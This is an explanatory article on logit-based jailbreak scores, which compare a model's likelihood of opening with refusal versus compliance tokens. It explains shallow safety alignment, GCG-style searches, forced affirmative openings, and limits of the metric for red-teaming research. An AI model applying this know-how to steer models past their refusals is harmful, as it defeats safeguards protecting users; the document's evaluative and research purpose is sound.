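# Logit-based jailbreak scores: measuring how far a prompt shifts a language model from refusal toward compliance

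## What is a logit-based jailbreak score, and why look at the first words of a reply?

A logit-based jailbreak score compares how likely a language model is to open its reply with a refusal, such as "Sorry", with how likely it is to open with compliance, such as "Sure". Researchers compute it just before the reply begins, so the model does not have to write anything. They use the score to measure how firmly a model refuses a request and to rank candidate prompts in automated searches for ways around the refusal.

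A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw number called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing the result by the sum over the whole vocabulary. For example, if a vocabulary had only three tokens, and after some request "Sorry" had a logit of 6, "Sure" had 4 and "The" had 3, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The logit margin is the compliance logit ("Sure") minus the refusal logit ("Sorry"), which here is −2. If rewording the request changed "Sorry" to 5 and "Sure" to 5.5, the margin would become +0.5, a shift of 2.5 toward compliance. Real models can begin a refusal or a compliant reply in many ways, so researchers choose a list of tokens for each,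 called the refusal set and the compliance set, and compare the two.

Models refuse because developers train them to. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, including text that nobody would want a public chatbot to produce. Developers then train it further on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and on judgements of which replies are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and direct preference optimisation, or DPO). *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional refusal training as teaching the model either to comply fully or to decline outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Refusal training probably does not remove the model's ability to write harmful text. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training only makes existing refusal patterns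 more probable, a conclusion it draws from studies of how reinforcement learning affects reasoning.

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a change to a prompt, that gets a model to do what its training taught it to decline. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for such weaknesses in order to learn about them. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students in Rome search for two hours each, which produced 1,364 conversations. Automated red-teaming uses a program to search instead. The usual summary of either kind of search is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that count as successful jailbreaks under a stated criterion. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes ASR as the field's standard metric. The rate depends heavily on the criterion. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova,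 Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that the judge of success may be a person, another language model or a simple search for certain phrases, and they argue that two rates support a comparison only if they are valid estimates of comparable things.

### Why the opening carries so much weight

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Once a reply begins "I cannot", the model is likely to continue with a refusal and unlikely to give a list of instructions.

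By 2023, people who wrote jailbreaks by hand had noticed that a model that starts agreeably often carries on agreeably. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into an objective for a computer search. They scored each candidate prompt by the probability that the model would open with a fixed affirmative sentence repeating the request. The logarithm of that probability is the target log-likelihood. They had considered scoring the likelihood of one particular harmful answer instead, but a request has many possible answers, and such a target fits only one request. They also considered scoring only the first token, but a prompt that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would make "Sure" more likely too, without being a jailbreak. Their paper had thus already raised the main worry about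 token-level proxies, which use one or a few tokens instead of judging the whole response.

The best-known explanation for why such a crude target works comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (June 2024). In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argued that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over its first few output tokens, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment. The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

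The evidence comes from two families of model, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging whether each reply was harmful. The safety-trained versions were strikingly uniform: the Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then took the base versions, which had no safety training, and forced their replies to begin with a refusal. The share of harmful replies fell steeply:

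| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A few words therefore had most of the effect of safety training, in models that had never received any. This result does not by itself show that safety training also works by changing the first few words, so the team compared each trained model with its base version at every position in the text of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and found that it was much larger over the first few tokens than later. When they gave the trained models the opening of a harmful answer to continue, the share of harmful replies rose from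 near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

Qi and colleagues attribute safety training's concentration on the first tokens to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write half a harmful answer and then change course. In RLHF, the reward applies to replies the model itself produces, and a model that consistently opens with a refusal rarely produces a compliant opening that could be penalised. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training on a token barely changes a base model's weights if the model is already nearly certain of that token, and after "I cannot" a base model is fairly confident about the rest of the refusal. The learning therefore happens mainly on the tokens that start the refusal. Their proof assumes near-certainty, but the probabilities they measured levelled off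 at around 0.5, so the measurements support a weaker version of the theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a different mechanism, in which later tokens receive a weaker training signal because they depend on longer stretches of context.

### From a target sentence to a direct comparison

If training acts on the opening of a reply, the opening is a natural place to measure its effect. The target log-likelihood is poorly suited to this because it gives the probability of one fixed sentence and doesn't directly measure how likely a refusal is. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) compared refusal and compliance at the first token of the reply, using base and safety-trained versions of three small models on 520 harmful prompts. It subtracted the strongest affirmative logit from the strongest refusal logit. With the sign reversed so that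 positive numbers favour compliance, the median logit margin moved from +3.8 in the base version to −1.5 in the safety-trained version for Qwen2.5-0.5B, from −0.8 to −12.7 for Llama-3.2-1B, and from −2.4 to −14.8 for gemma-2-2b. Training moved the margin toward refusal on at least 97.5% of prompts in every family.

Two of the three base models already leaned slightly toward refusal, so a negative margin alone does not prove that a model has had safety training. Li and Liu also checked that refusals start at the first token. On unmodified prompts, the model's top choice was in their refusal set 92.1% to 98.8% of the time, and most of the rest opened with longer preambles such as "I'm sorry, but". They limit their claim to the first-token refusal margin under changes to the end of a prompt, "not to model safety as a whole".

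### Where the first words settle less

A reply that starts safely usually stays safe, but not always. Xiangyu Qi put it more strongly to O'Regan (2025), in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*: "If the first few tokens are safe, then it will be safe." But Qi does not claim in his paper on shallow alignment that it explains every vulnerability. In that paper's table, Llama-2-7B base produced harmful text after "I cannot" in about one case in six. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage placed many tokens into a refusal could still turn the reply from refusal to compliance.

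The concentration also depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared how strongly standard DPO and a staged training scheme suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Across three models, the average suppression between positions 20 and 100 of the reply was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged scheme. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a design in which the model first writes an assessment of the request and then a token that records its decision. The effect of training in this design spreads over the assessment, peaks around the decision token and fades afterwards, so a score computed only from the first token measures the wrong position. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal response to harm also continues past the opening. This response becomes easier to detect as a harmful reply gets longer, but only at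 special marker tokens that the researchers insert. It is hard to detect at the reply's ordinary tokens.

Reasoning models are a larger complication because they write a chain of thought before the answer, so the first token they produce is not the first token of the reply to the user. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled up to 25 answers to each of 1,946 prompts from four such models. The outcomes varied much less when they held the chain of thought fixed, so the prompt alone did not always determine whether a model refused.

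Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, place the decision earlier. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the first thinking token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 (the chance that it ranks a random refusal above a random compliance; 0.5 is guessing). The two findings are compatible because the outcome can be predictable on most prompts and still undecided on some. The identity of that first token predicted almost nothing, which matters more for a token-level score. But this control used only the token the model produced, not the logits of the alternatives, so a logit margin at that position might still predict refusal better.

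In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the first word revealed little about whether the two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models they sampled would comply, because both nearly always opened with something like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. The position still mattered, since forcing a single safety-related word there cut the attack success rate from 49.2% to 20.1% on one model and from 37.4% to 4.5% on the other. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) includes "Okay" in its compliance set for diffusion language models, which fill in a reply over several passes instead of strictly from left to right. Using that set at the start of a reasoning trace would count many eventual refusals as compliance.

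### Three questions inside the word "jailbroken"

Even a perfect reading of a reply's first words would leave much unanswered, because "jailbroken" combines three questions: whether the model avoided refusing, whether it addressed the request, and whether its answer would help someone do harm.

Early studies often counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the response did not begin with a phrase from a list of refusals, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) recounts. But a response can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing useful. Toxic language is not a reliable sign of success either, because a response can be full of it without addressing the request, or give dangerous help in neutral prose. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing automated evaluations overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgement, partly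 because prompts that get past a model's refusals tend to make its answers worse.

A reply can also open with a refusal and then address part of the request harmlessly. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. This training rewards a reply for being as helpful as the safety policy allows, rather than for refusing. In one of their examples, GPT-5 answers a technical question about igniting fireworks with "Sorry", withholds the figures, and then points to the relevant safety standards and offers to draft a checklist. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is likewise designed to keep the refusal while adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. As models answer this way more often, an opening "Sorry" becomes a weaker sign of what the rest of the reply contains.

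A response-level judge, which can be a person, classifier or language model, reads the full reply to decide whether it addresses the request and whether it would help someone do harm. A logit-based score measures only whether the model avoids refusing, and only partly, because it compares two lists of tokens at one position before the reply exists. In the invented example above, where the margin is +0.5, about one sampled reply in twenty would open with "The", which is on neither list, and a reply that opened with "Sure" could still go on to decline.

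## How is the score calculated?

In its simplest form, the score takes two logits from a single reading of the prompt, which researchers call a forward pass:

margin = compliance logit − refusal logit

This difference has an exact meaning in terms of probability. Dividing the probability of "Sure" by the probability of "Sorry" cancels the sum in the softmax function, so the ratio depends only on the two logits:

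probability of "Sure" ÷ probability of "Sorry" = *e* to the power of the margin

The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds that the response opens with "Sure" rather than "Sorry". At zero, the two openings are equally likely. At −2, "Sorry" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Sure". Each one-unit increase in the margin multiplies the odds of "Sure" by about 2.7.

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the margin. Logits of 6 and 4 give a margin of −2, and so do logits of 106 and 104. Log-probabilities give the same margin as logits, because each token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens.

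Multiplying every logit by the same number changes the margin. Doubling logits of 6 and 4 moves the margin from −2 to −4 and raises the odds in favour of "Sorry" from 7.4 to about 55. A chatbot's temperature setting rescales the logits in this way, dividing each one by a chosen number before the softmax, so a margin computed from raw logits gives the odds at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, a margin of −4 means the same odds in any model, but the same rewording may shift the margin further in a model whose logits vary over a wider range. Dividing the margin by the magnitude of its gradient removes the effect of uniform rescaling, because both grow by the same factor.

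### From two tokens to two sets

A model can refuse or comply with many different first words, so researchers need a rule for combining the tokens in each set. Li and Liu take the largest logit on each side:

maximum-based margin = largest compliance logit − largest refusal logit

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, count every token in each set instead. With the sign reversed so that positive numbers again favour compliance, their formula is:

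log-sum-exp margin = log(sum of *e*^logit over the compliance set) − log(sum of *e*^logit over the refusal set)

The softmax sum cancels here too, so the result is the log of the odds that the reply opens with a token in the compliance set rather than one in the refusal set.

The log-sum-exp of a set is at least its largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of tokens, so the length of a list can affect the result. Li and Liu's lists have 8 affirmative entries and 24 refusal entries. With lists of that length, log-sum-exp could add up to 2.1 to the compliance side and up to 3.2 to the refusal side. Under the maximum rule, an extra synonym with a low logit has no effect.

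A third version needs no set of compliance tokens. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) add up the probabilities of the refusal tokens, divide by the total probability of all other tokens, and take the log. With the sign reversed to match the earlier three-token example, the score changes from −2 to about −1.7 because "The" now counts against refusal. However, this version treats an opening that leads to nonsense or a change of subject the same as one that leads to an answer.

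### A worked example

In this example, someone rewords a request, and the refusal and compliance sets each contain two tokens. All the logits below are invented.

| | Refusal logits | Compliance logits | Maximum-based margin | Log-sum-exp margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14.0, 12.0 | 10.0, 9.5 | −4.0 | −3.65 |
| Changed prompt | 11.5, 10.0 | 11.0, 10.8 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| Shift | | | 3.5 | 3.55 |

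The maximum-based margin starts at 10.0 − 14.0 = −4.0 and ends at 11.0 − 11.5 = −0.5, a shift of 3.5 toward compliance. The strongest refusal token goes from about 55 times as likely as the strongest compliance token to about 1.6 times as likely. Despite this large shift, refusal still scores higher than compliance under both rules.

Only the difference between the refusal and compliance logits helps predict how the model will open its reply. The fall of 2.5 in refusal and the rise of 1.0 in compliance can't be interpreted separately. Adding 2.5 to every logit of the changed prompt would not change its probabilities, but refusal would then appear to have stayed the same and compliance to have risen by 3.5.

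The two rules can also give margins with opposite signs. For example, the refusal set might have one token with a logit of 11.0, and the compliance set three tokens with logits of 10.8, 10.7 and 10.5. The maximum-based margin is then −0.2, which slightly favours refusal. The log-sum-exp margin is about +0.77, which favours compliance, because the three compliance tokens together are about 2.2 times as likely as the refusal token.

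The maximum-based margin suits studies that use greedy decoding, while studies that sample replies should use the log-sum-exp margin at their sampling temperature. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so in this example it would always open with the refusal, provided that no token outside the two sets has a logit above 11.0. If it samples at a temperature of 1, about 68% of the replies that open with a listed token would open with compliance. Lower temperatures favour the top token more. Dividing each logit by the temperature before applying the formula gives the log-sum-exp margin at that temperature. In this example, the margin crosses zero at a temperature of about 0.28, below which the refusal is the more likely opening. The maximum-based margin keeps the same sign at every temperature.

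### How the margin differs from target log-likelihood

The target log-likelihood adds up one log-probability for each token of the fixed affirmative sentence, given the prompt and the words before it. Refusal enters only indirectly, as one of the many alternatives that compete with each target token for probability. "Sure" can gain at the expense of any of them, so its likelihood can improve while refusal stays on top. Refusal can even pull further ahead, as in this invented case:

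| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Everything else | Log-probability of "Sure" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 40% | 5% | 55% | −3.00 | −2.08 |
| Changed prompt | 80% | 8% | 12% | −2.53 | −2.30 |

The changed prompt is a better jailbreak when scored by the log-probability of "Sure", but slightly worse when scored by the margin, and the model is now twice as likely as before to open with "Sorry". From a token's probability alone, we can be sure it is the most likely token only if that probability exceeds 50%.

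The same fault occurs in attacks on image classifiers, where the aim is to alter a picture slightly so that the program mislabels it. Several standard methods push down the probability of the correct label. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Difference Maximization*, show why that can mislead, using two altered versions of one picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes:

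| | Correct label | Strongest wrong label | Loss on correct label | Wrong logit minus correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, attack fails | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | −0.40 |
| Second version, attack succeeds | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | +0.50 |

The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label, so an attacker who looks only at the loss would prefer the first version. That version fails because the probability taken from the correct label is spread over nine wrong labels, and none of them overtakes it. The difference between the two logits has the right sign in both cases. The loss in this example tracks only the outcome the attacker wants to displace, and target log-likelihood tracks only the one the attacker wants to promote, so neither compares that outcome with its competitor. A single pair of images shows that this fault can occur, but doesn't show how often.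 Liu and colleagues also argue that methods that maximise the difference directly tend to get stuck in local optima, so the better measure may be harder to optimise.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a one-sided score for refusal, the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct opens its reply with "I can't". That phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 prompts, and the score reached an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced sample. If a rewording makes the model refuse with "Sorry" instead of "I can't", the score falls as it would if the model had started to comply.

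A long target sentence can also distort the score. Suppose a target has ten tokens, and rewording the prompt lowers the log-probability of the first by 0.5 but raises that of each of the other nine by 0.3. The total rises by 2.2 even though the model has become less likely to start the sentence, because the later terms measure how likely the model is to continue the sentence if it has already begun to comply.

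Those later terms help identify off-topic replies. Zou and colleagues' target repeats the request, so a prompt that makes the model start with "Sure" and then go off topic scores poorly on the rest of the sentence. A first-token margin does not distinguish that prompt from a real jailbreak. The margin gives a better comparison between refusal and compliance at one position, but it loses the little information the longer target provides about the subject of the reply.

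### Choosing the token sets

Most of the judgement in the calculation goes into choosing the two sets of tokens, which the formulas take as given. Li and Liu prompted models with harmful, benign and neutral requests, collected the first tokens of the replies and curated the lists by hand. Their affirmative list includes words such as "Certainly", "Sure" and "Here". Their refusal list includes obvious entries such as "Sorry" and "cannot", but also "However", "Instead" and "dangerous", which could begin a helpful answer too. Arditi and colleagues instead chose one or two tokens for each family of models from that family's most common refusal phrases. These short lists fit one family closely but need checking again for each new one.

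The opening words of compliant answers are harder to list than those of refusals because people ask for many different things, and a direct answer often starts with its subject. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, finds that refusals typically begin with "I", while the first tokens of replies to harmless requests vary widely. The most likely of those, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports how Llama-3.1-8B begins its answers when it doesn't refuse open-ended questions from WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The most common openings were "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%). Neither is on Li and Liu's affirmative list, and they class "the" as neutral. Li and Liu used different prompts, so their lists may have worked well on those. But on questions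 like those in WMDP, a compliance set of "Sure" and its synonyms would miss more than half of the answers.

The token "I" is hard to classify because it opens both refusals ("I cannot") and replies that may partly or fully comply ("I understand", "I can explain"). Leaving it out of the refusal set would miss most refusals by some models, while including it counts some compliant replies as refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* checked this on its own data, with ten replies to each prompt from Llama-3.1-8B and eight from Qwen3-8B. "I" for Llama, and "I" or "As" for Qwen, opened the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. This is good evidence for using "I" with those two models on that kind of question, but weaker evidence for using it on prompts rewritten to change how the model begins its reply, which a jailbreak score must handle.

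Li and Liu's printed refusal list has no separate entry for "I". Yet the first token of Llama-3.2-1B's replies was in their refusal set on at least 92% of harmful prompts, and Llama models usually refuse with "I can't" or "I cannot". Most likely, "I" was counted as the first token of a longer entry such as "I am programmed", because a score read at one position can use only the first token of a phrase. If so, the measured margin for Llama depends heavily on "I", the most ambiguous token available.

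One remedy is to score a longer phrase, as *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* does with "I can't", but this misses refusals worded differently. Another is to remove the ambiguity through training. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) adds one special token to the start of every refusal in the training data and a different one to the start of every other reply. The model learns to write one of these tokens first, so the margin can be calculated from those two alone. The paper cautions that a refusal token doesn't guarantee a refusal message. This method also requires training the model, so it doesn't help a researcher who is testing someone else's.

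Even an unambiguous word can correspond to several tokens. Tokenisers usually treat "Sure", "sure" and "Sure" with a space in front as different entries, and if the list contains the wrong one, the score measures a token the model would hardly ever write at the start of a reply. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* had to combine two token sequences for "I can't", because the straight and the curly apostrophe have different tokens. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Qwen3-1.7B. It looked for the direction in the model's internal state that goes with declining to answer, then ranked the vocabulary by how strongly that direction promotes each token. The top ten were all versions of the word "as". The paper studied a model admitting that it doesn't know something, so this result is only weak evidence about which words open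 safety refusals.

English token lists can fail completely when the model replies in another language. A French reply may open with "Désolé" or "Voici", which English lists don't contain. The formula still gives a score, even when the listed tokens are very unlikely. If the listed refusal tokens have a combined probability of 0.02% and the listed compliance tokens 0.04%, the log-sum-exp margin is +0.69, which looks like a lean toward compliance even though 99.94% of replies would open with something else. Reporting the total probability of the two sets beside the margin would reveal such cases.

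Weng and colleagues tested whether their refusal tokens measured anything specific to refusal. They computed the score inside the network, before and after each component acted, to see which components pushed the model toward refusing harmful requests. They then repeated the calculation with 16 matched control vocabularies and compared the results as a ratio. A ratio near one would mean that a component pushed toward the refusal tokens no more than toward the control tokens. Across 18 pairs of models, the ratio for the MLP layers, one of the two main kinds of component, rose from 1.10 in base models to 4.20 after further training. The refusal tokens therefore seem to capture something specific to refusal in these models, though not necessarily every way of refusing.

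Scores based on different token sets are also hard to compare, sometimes even within a single paper. Li and Liu take the maximum over their lists in most of their analysis, but they use a single pair, "I'm sorry" and "Absolutely", to compare the margins that remain after different prompt changes. To compare models of different sizes, they pair "I'm sorry" with the highest-scoring token from a list drawn from their jailbreaks. They advise against comparing margin sizes across models with different tokenisers.

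### Where in the text to take the reading

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, which marks the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the model's reply. The score should be calculated at the last position of the complete template, where the next token is the first token of the reply. Without the final markers, the model may continue the user's sentence instead of answering it, and the margin then has little to do with refusal. Each model family has its own template, and Arditi and colleagues used the default one for each. Li and Liu applied the chat template to their base models as well as the trained ones, which kept the input identical, although a template is unfamiliar text to a model without chat training.

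The template may also include a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or operator. Arditi and colleagues altered models so that they largely stopped refusing, then tested them with 12 different system prompts. Across the 12 prompts, the altered Llama-2 7B had a mean attack success rate of 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points, while the altered Qwen 7B had a mean of 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. These are success rates for altered models rather than margins, but first-token logits also depend on the system prompt, so a reported margin should come with the system prompt used.

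For reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, Weng and colleagues measure the score immediately before the first visible token of the answer. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, they measured how much more the MLP layers pushed toward refusal on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The difference was small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the median at that point was 13.94. The start of the answer is therefore the best of these points to measure the score in these models. Measuring it there takes more compute, because the model must first write out its reasoning, and the result depends on which chain of thought the model produces.

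### What access the score needs

For a model without a chain of thought, the calculation takes one forward pass and no gradients. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can see every logit. Arditi and colleagues say that generating the full reply and checking whether it refuses is the most accurate test, but they use a token score because it takes much less compute for many prompts and large models.

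A researcher can calculate the margin without the model's weights by using a commercial interface that returns log-probabilities for the first token, provided that it includes the tokens in question. These interfaces usually return only the most likely tokens, often up to 20, so the compliance tokens may be missing when a model refuses firmly. At Llama-3.2-1B's median margin of −12.7, the strongest compliance token is about three millionths as likely as the strongest refusal token. When a compliance token is missing, the researcher can still put an upper limit on the margin. If "Sorry" has a log-probability of −0.05 and the twentieth token has −9.0, then "Sure" can be no higher than −9.0, and the margin between them is at most −8.95. This shows that refusal is far more likely, but the researcher could not detect a shift from −14 to −10.

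The restriction affects searches more because they rank candidates by small differences. When Li and Liu limited their search to the top 20 tokens, its first choice matched the full-logit choice on at most 18% of prompts. They nevertheless write in an appendix that the search applies unchanged to closed models behind a commercial interface, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

Evidence about which current interfaces return log-probabilities is patchy, and much of it comes from users. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user confirms that requesting the top 20 log-probabilities works with GPT-4.1 nano, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. Another thread there, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." OpenAI now recommends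 GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use, but the forum reports concern earlier models, so they don't show whether these two return log-probabilities. On Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash failed, and a reply confirmed that Gemini did not yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface, though this doesn't show what Google's native interface returns.

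If an interface returns only text, a researcher can sample many replies and count how many open with a token from each set. The log of the ratio of the two counts estimates the log-sum-exp margin at the sampling temperature. This works when both kinds of opening are reasonably common. At a margin of −12.7, for example, a researcher would expect only one compliant opening for roughly every 330,000 refusals.

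## How well does the score predict whether a model refuses?

Predicting a refusal from the margin takes two steps. The first is to calculate the odds of a compliant opening from the margin, which works if the token lists fit the model. The second is to infer from the opening whether the model will refuse. The reliability of that inference has to be measured, because a model may answer after opening with "Sorry" or decline after opening with "Sure".

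An invented example shows how much the refusal rate depends on whether replies continue the way they open. Suppose a request has a log-sum-exp margin of −2 and every reply opens with a listed token, so about 88% of replies open with a refusal. If 95% of those replies keep refusing, and 10% of the replies with a compliant opening turn into refusals, the model refuses about 85% of the time (0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.10). Another prompt has the same margin but asks the model to decline first and answer afterwards, so only 20% of the replies that open with a refusal keep refusing. With the other figures unchanged, the model refuses about 19% of the time. The margin is a good predictor only if prompts like the second one are rare.

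A correlation between the margin and whether the model refuses is weaker evidence than correct predictions on prompts the researchers had not seen. Neither shows that whatever moves the margin also causes the refusal.

### What the comparison with base models can show

If the margin measures refusal, safety training should lower it. Li and Liu compared base and safety-trained models on 520 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions. The safety-trained model had the lower margin on 97.5% to 99.8% of the requests, depending on the model family. The average drop was 5.0 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 11.4 for Llama-3.2-1B and 11.6 for gemma-2-2b.

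This is good evidence that the margin responds to safety training. But it comes from comparing models on the same request, and someone who wants to predict refusals usually needs to compare different requests on one model. Li and Liu provide less evidence about that. They plot the refusal logit for harmful and neutral requests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it tends to be higher for the harmful ones, but a refusal logit means little without the corresponding compliance logit.

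Their census of first tokens has a similar limit. They fixed the list of refusal tokens before running the census, so they could not have picked tokens to suit the result. The model's most likely first token was on the list for more than 90% of the unmodified requests. The maximum-based margin is negative whenever that happens, so it predicted refusal for at least that share of requests. But a rule that predicted refusal for every harmful request would have done about as well, because these models open nearly all such replies with a refusal. A proper test of prediction needs prompts that the model answers as well as prompts that it refuses.

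The margin might also help rank models by how easily they give way. Li and Liu measured how often each model complied, and stayed on topic, after they added a short affirmative phrase to the end of the request. Their success rates for two such phrases line up with the median margins:

| Model | Median margin after safety training | Success, first phrase | Success, second phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
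| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −1.5 | 58.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.7 | 22.9% | 58.7% |
| Gemma, 2B | −14.8 | 20.4% | 13.9% |

The three models fall in the expected order, but that would happen by chance one time in six. In the Gemma row, the margin also comes from a different model (gemma-2-2b) than the success rates (the older gemma-2b-it). The ranking of the families changes in an appendix, where Li and Liu use other model sizes and another pair of tokens. There, Qwen has the largest gaps between refusal and compliance, and Llama's are only 2 to 4 units. Model size may explain part of that reversal, and the choice of tokens probably explains some of the rest. A lower raw margin therefore doesn't show that one family is more robust than another.

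### Why Li and Liu call their main result a consistency check

Li and Liu argue that the margin predicts successful jailbreaks, based on a comparison of four kinds of prompt ending: those found by their own search, those found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, random characters, and a plain affirmative phrase. They measured the margin for each AdvBench request with the ending added, then compared the median margin for each kind of ending with its success rate. In all three model families, the kinds with higher median margins also succeeded more often.

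They call this an "internal consistency check" because their search chooses endings that raise the margin, so high margins are expected. The endings' high success rate is more informative, but the search also selects for other properties, such as text to which the model assigns high probability. One of those properties could explain the success, with the high margin as a by-product.

Li and Liu reply that the pattern also holds for the random characters and the affirmative phrase, neither of which came from a search for higher margins. They say this rules out an artefact of their objective. The reply supports their case, but I'd put less weight on it than they do, because the remaining evidence is only the order of two medians in each family.

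 GCG doesn't add much independent evidence either, because it maximises the target log-likelihood, which is a close relative of the margin.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the result shows. The main text states that margins tracked success more closely than the length of an ending or the novelty of its tokens did. The appendix, which is more convincing on this point, gives no such ranking and notes that testing it would take a search with an unrelated objective.

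Median margins could rank the kinds of ending perfectly by success rate even if the margin didn't help predict which prompts within each kind will succeed. Suppose one kind of ending has a median margin of −3 and succeeds 20% of the time, and another has a median of +1 and succeeds 60% of the time. Within each kind, the prompts that succeed could have the same distribution of margins as the prompts that fail.

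A margin of zero or above, which Li and Liu also describe as a formal sufficient condition for success, guarantees success only as their equations define it. A token outside both lists can be the most likely opening, and a reply that opens with compliance can turn into a refusal, so Li and Liu use a language model to judge the actual replies.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* comes closer to testing individual prompts. Its score, the log-probability of "I can't", ranked a random refused prompt above a random answered one about 76% of the time. This is clearly better than guessing, but the score would make a poor filter. A margin with fuller token lists might do better, because the model also refused in other words.

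### When a refusal and a successful jailbreak open with the same word

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, tested more directly how a reply's opening relates to the full reply. To explain why particular jailbreaks work, they needed a measure that took less compute than generating a whole reply each time. They used 10,800 jailbreak prompts built with 35 methods, let each model write up to 512 tokens, and used the automatic grader from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, to decide which attempts succeeded. They then selected the pairs in which the model refused the original request but answered the jailbreak version.

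The refusal and the successful jailbreak in a pair began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2-2B (5.5%), ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. The first word could not be used to tell the two responses apart in those pairs.

The matches were very common in a few jailbreak methods and rare in most others. Kumar and Ahuja find this reassuring because a researcher can largely anticipate which prompts will cause trouble, but doing so requires knowing how each prompt was made. The 10% average is a poor guide to a new method, because almost none of its prompts could be matches, or most of them could.

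The paper describes two of the failures. In one, the reply opened with "I cannot" and then gave a second, compliant answer under a separate heading, as the prompt had asked. In the other, the prompt specified a numbered format, so the reply opened with the Roman numeral "I", which matched the "I" of the original refusal. Scoring the longer phrase "I cannot" would have avoided the second failure but not the first, because any score based only on the opening would count that reply as a refusal.

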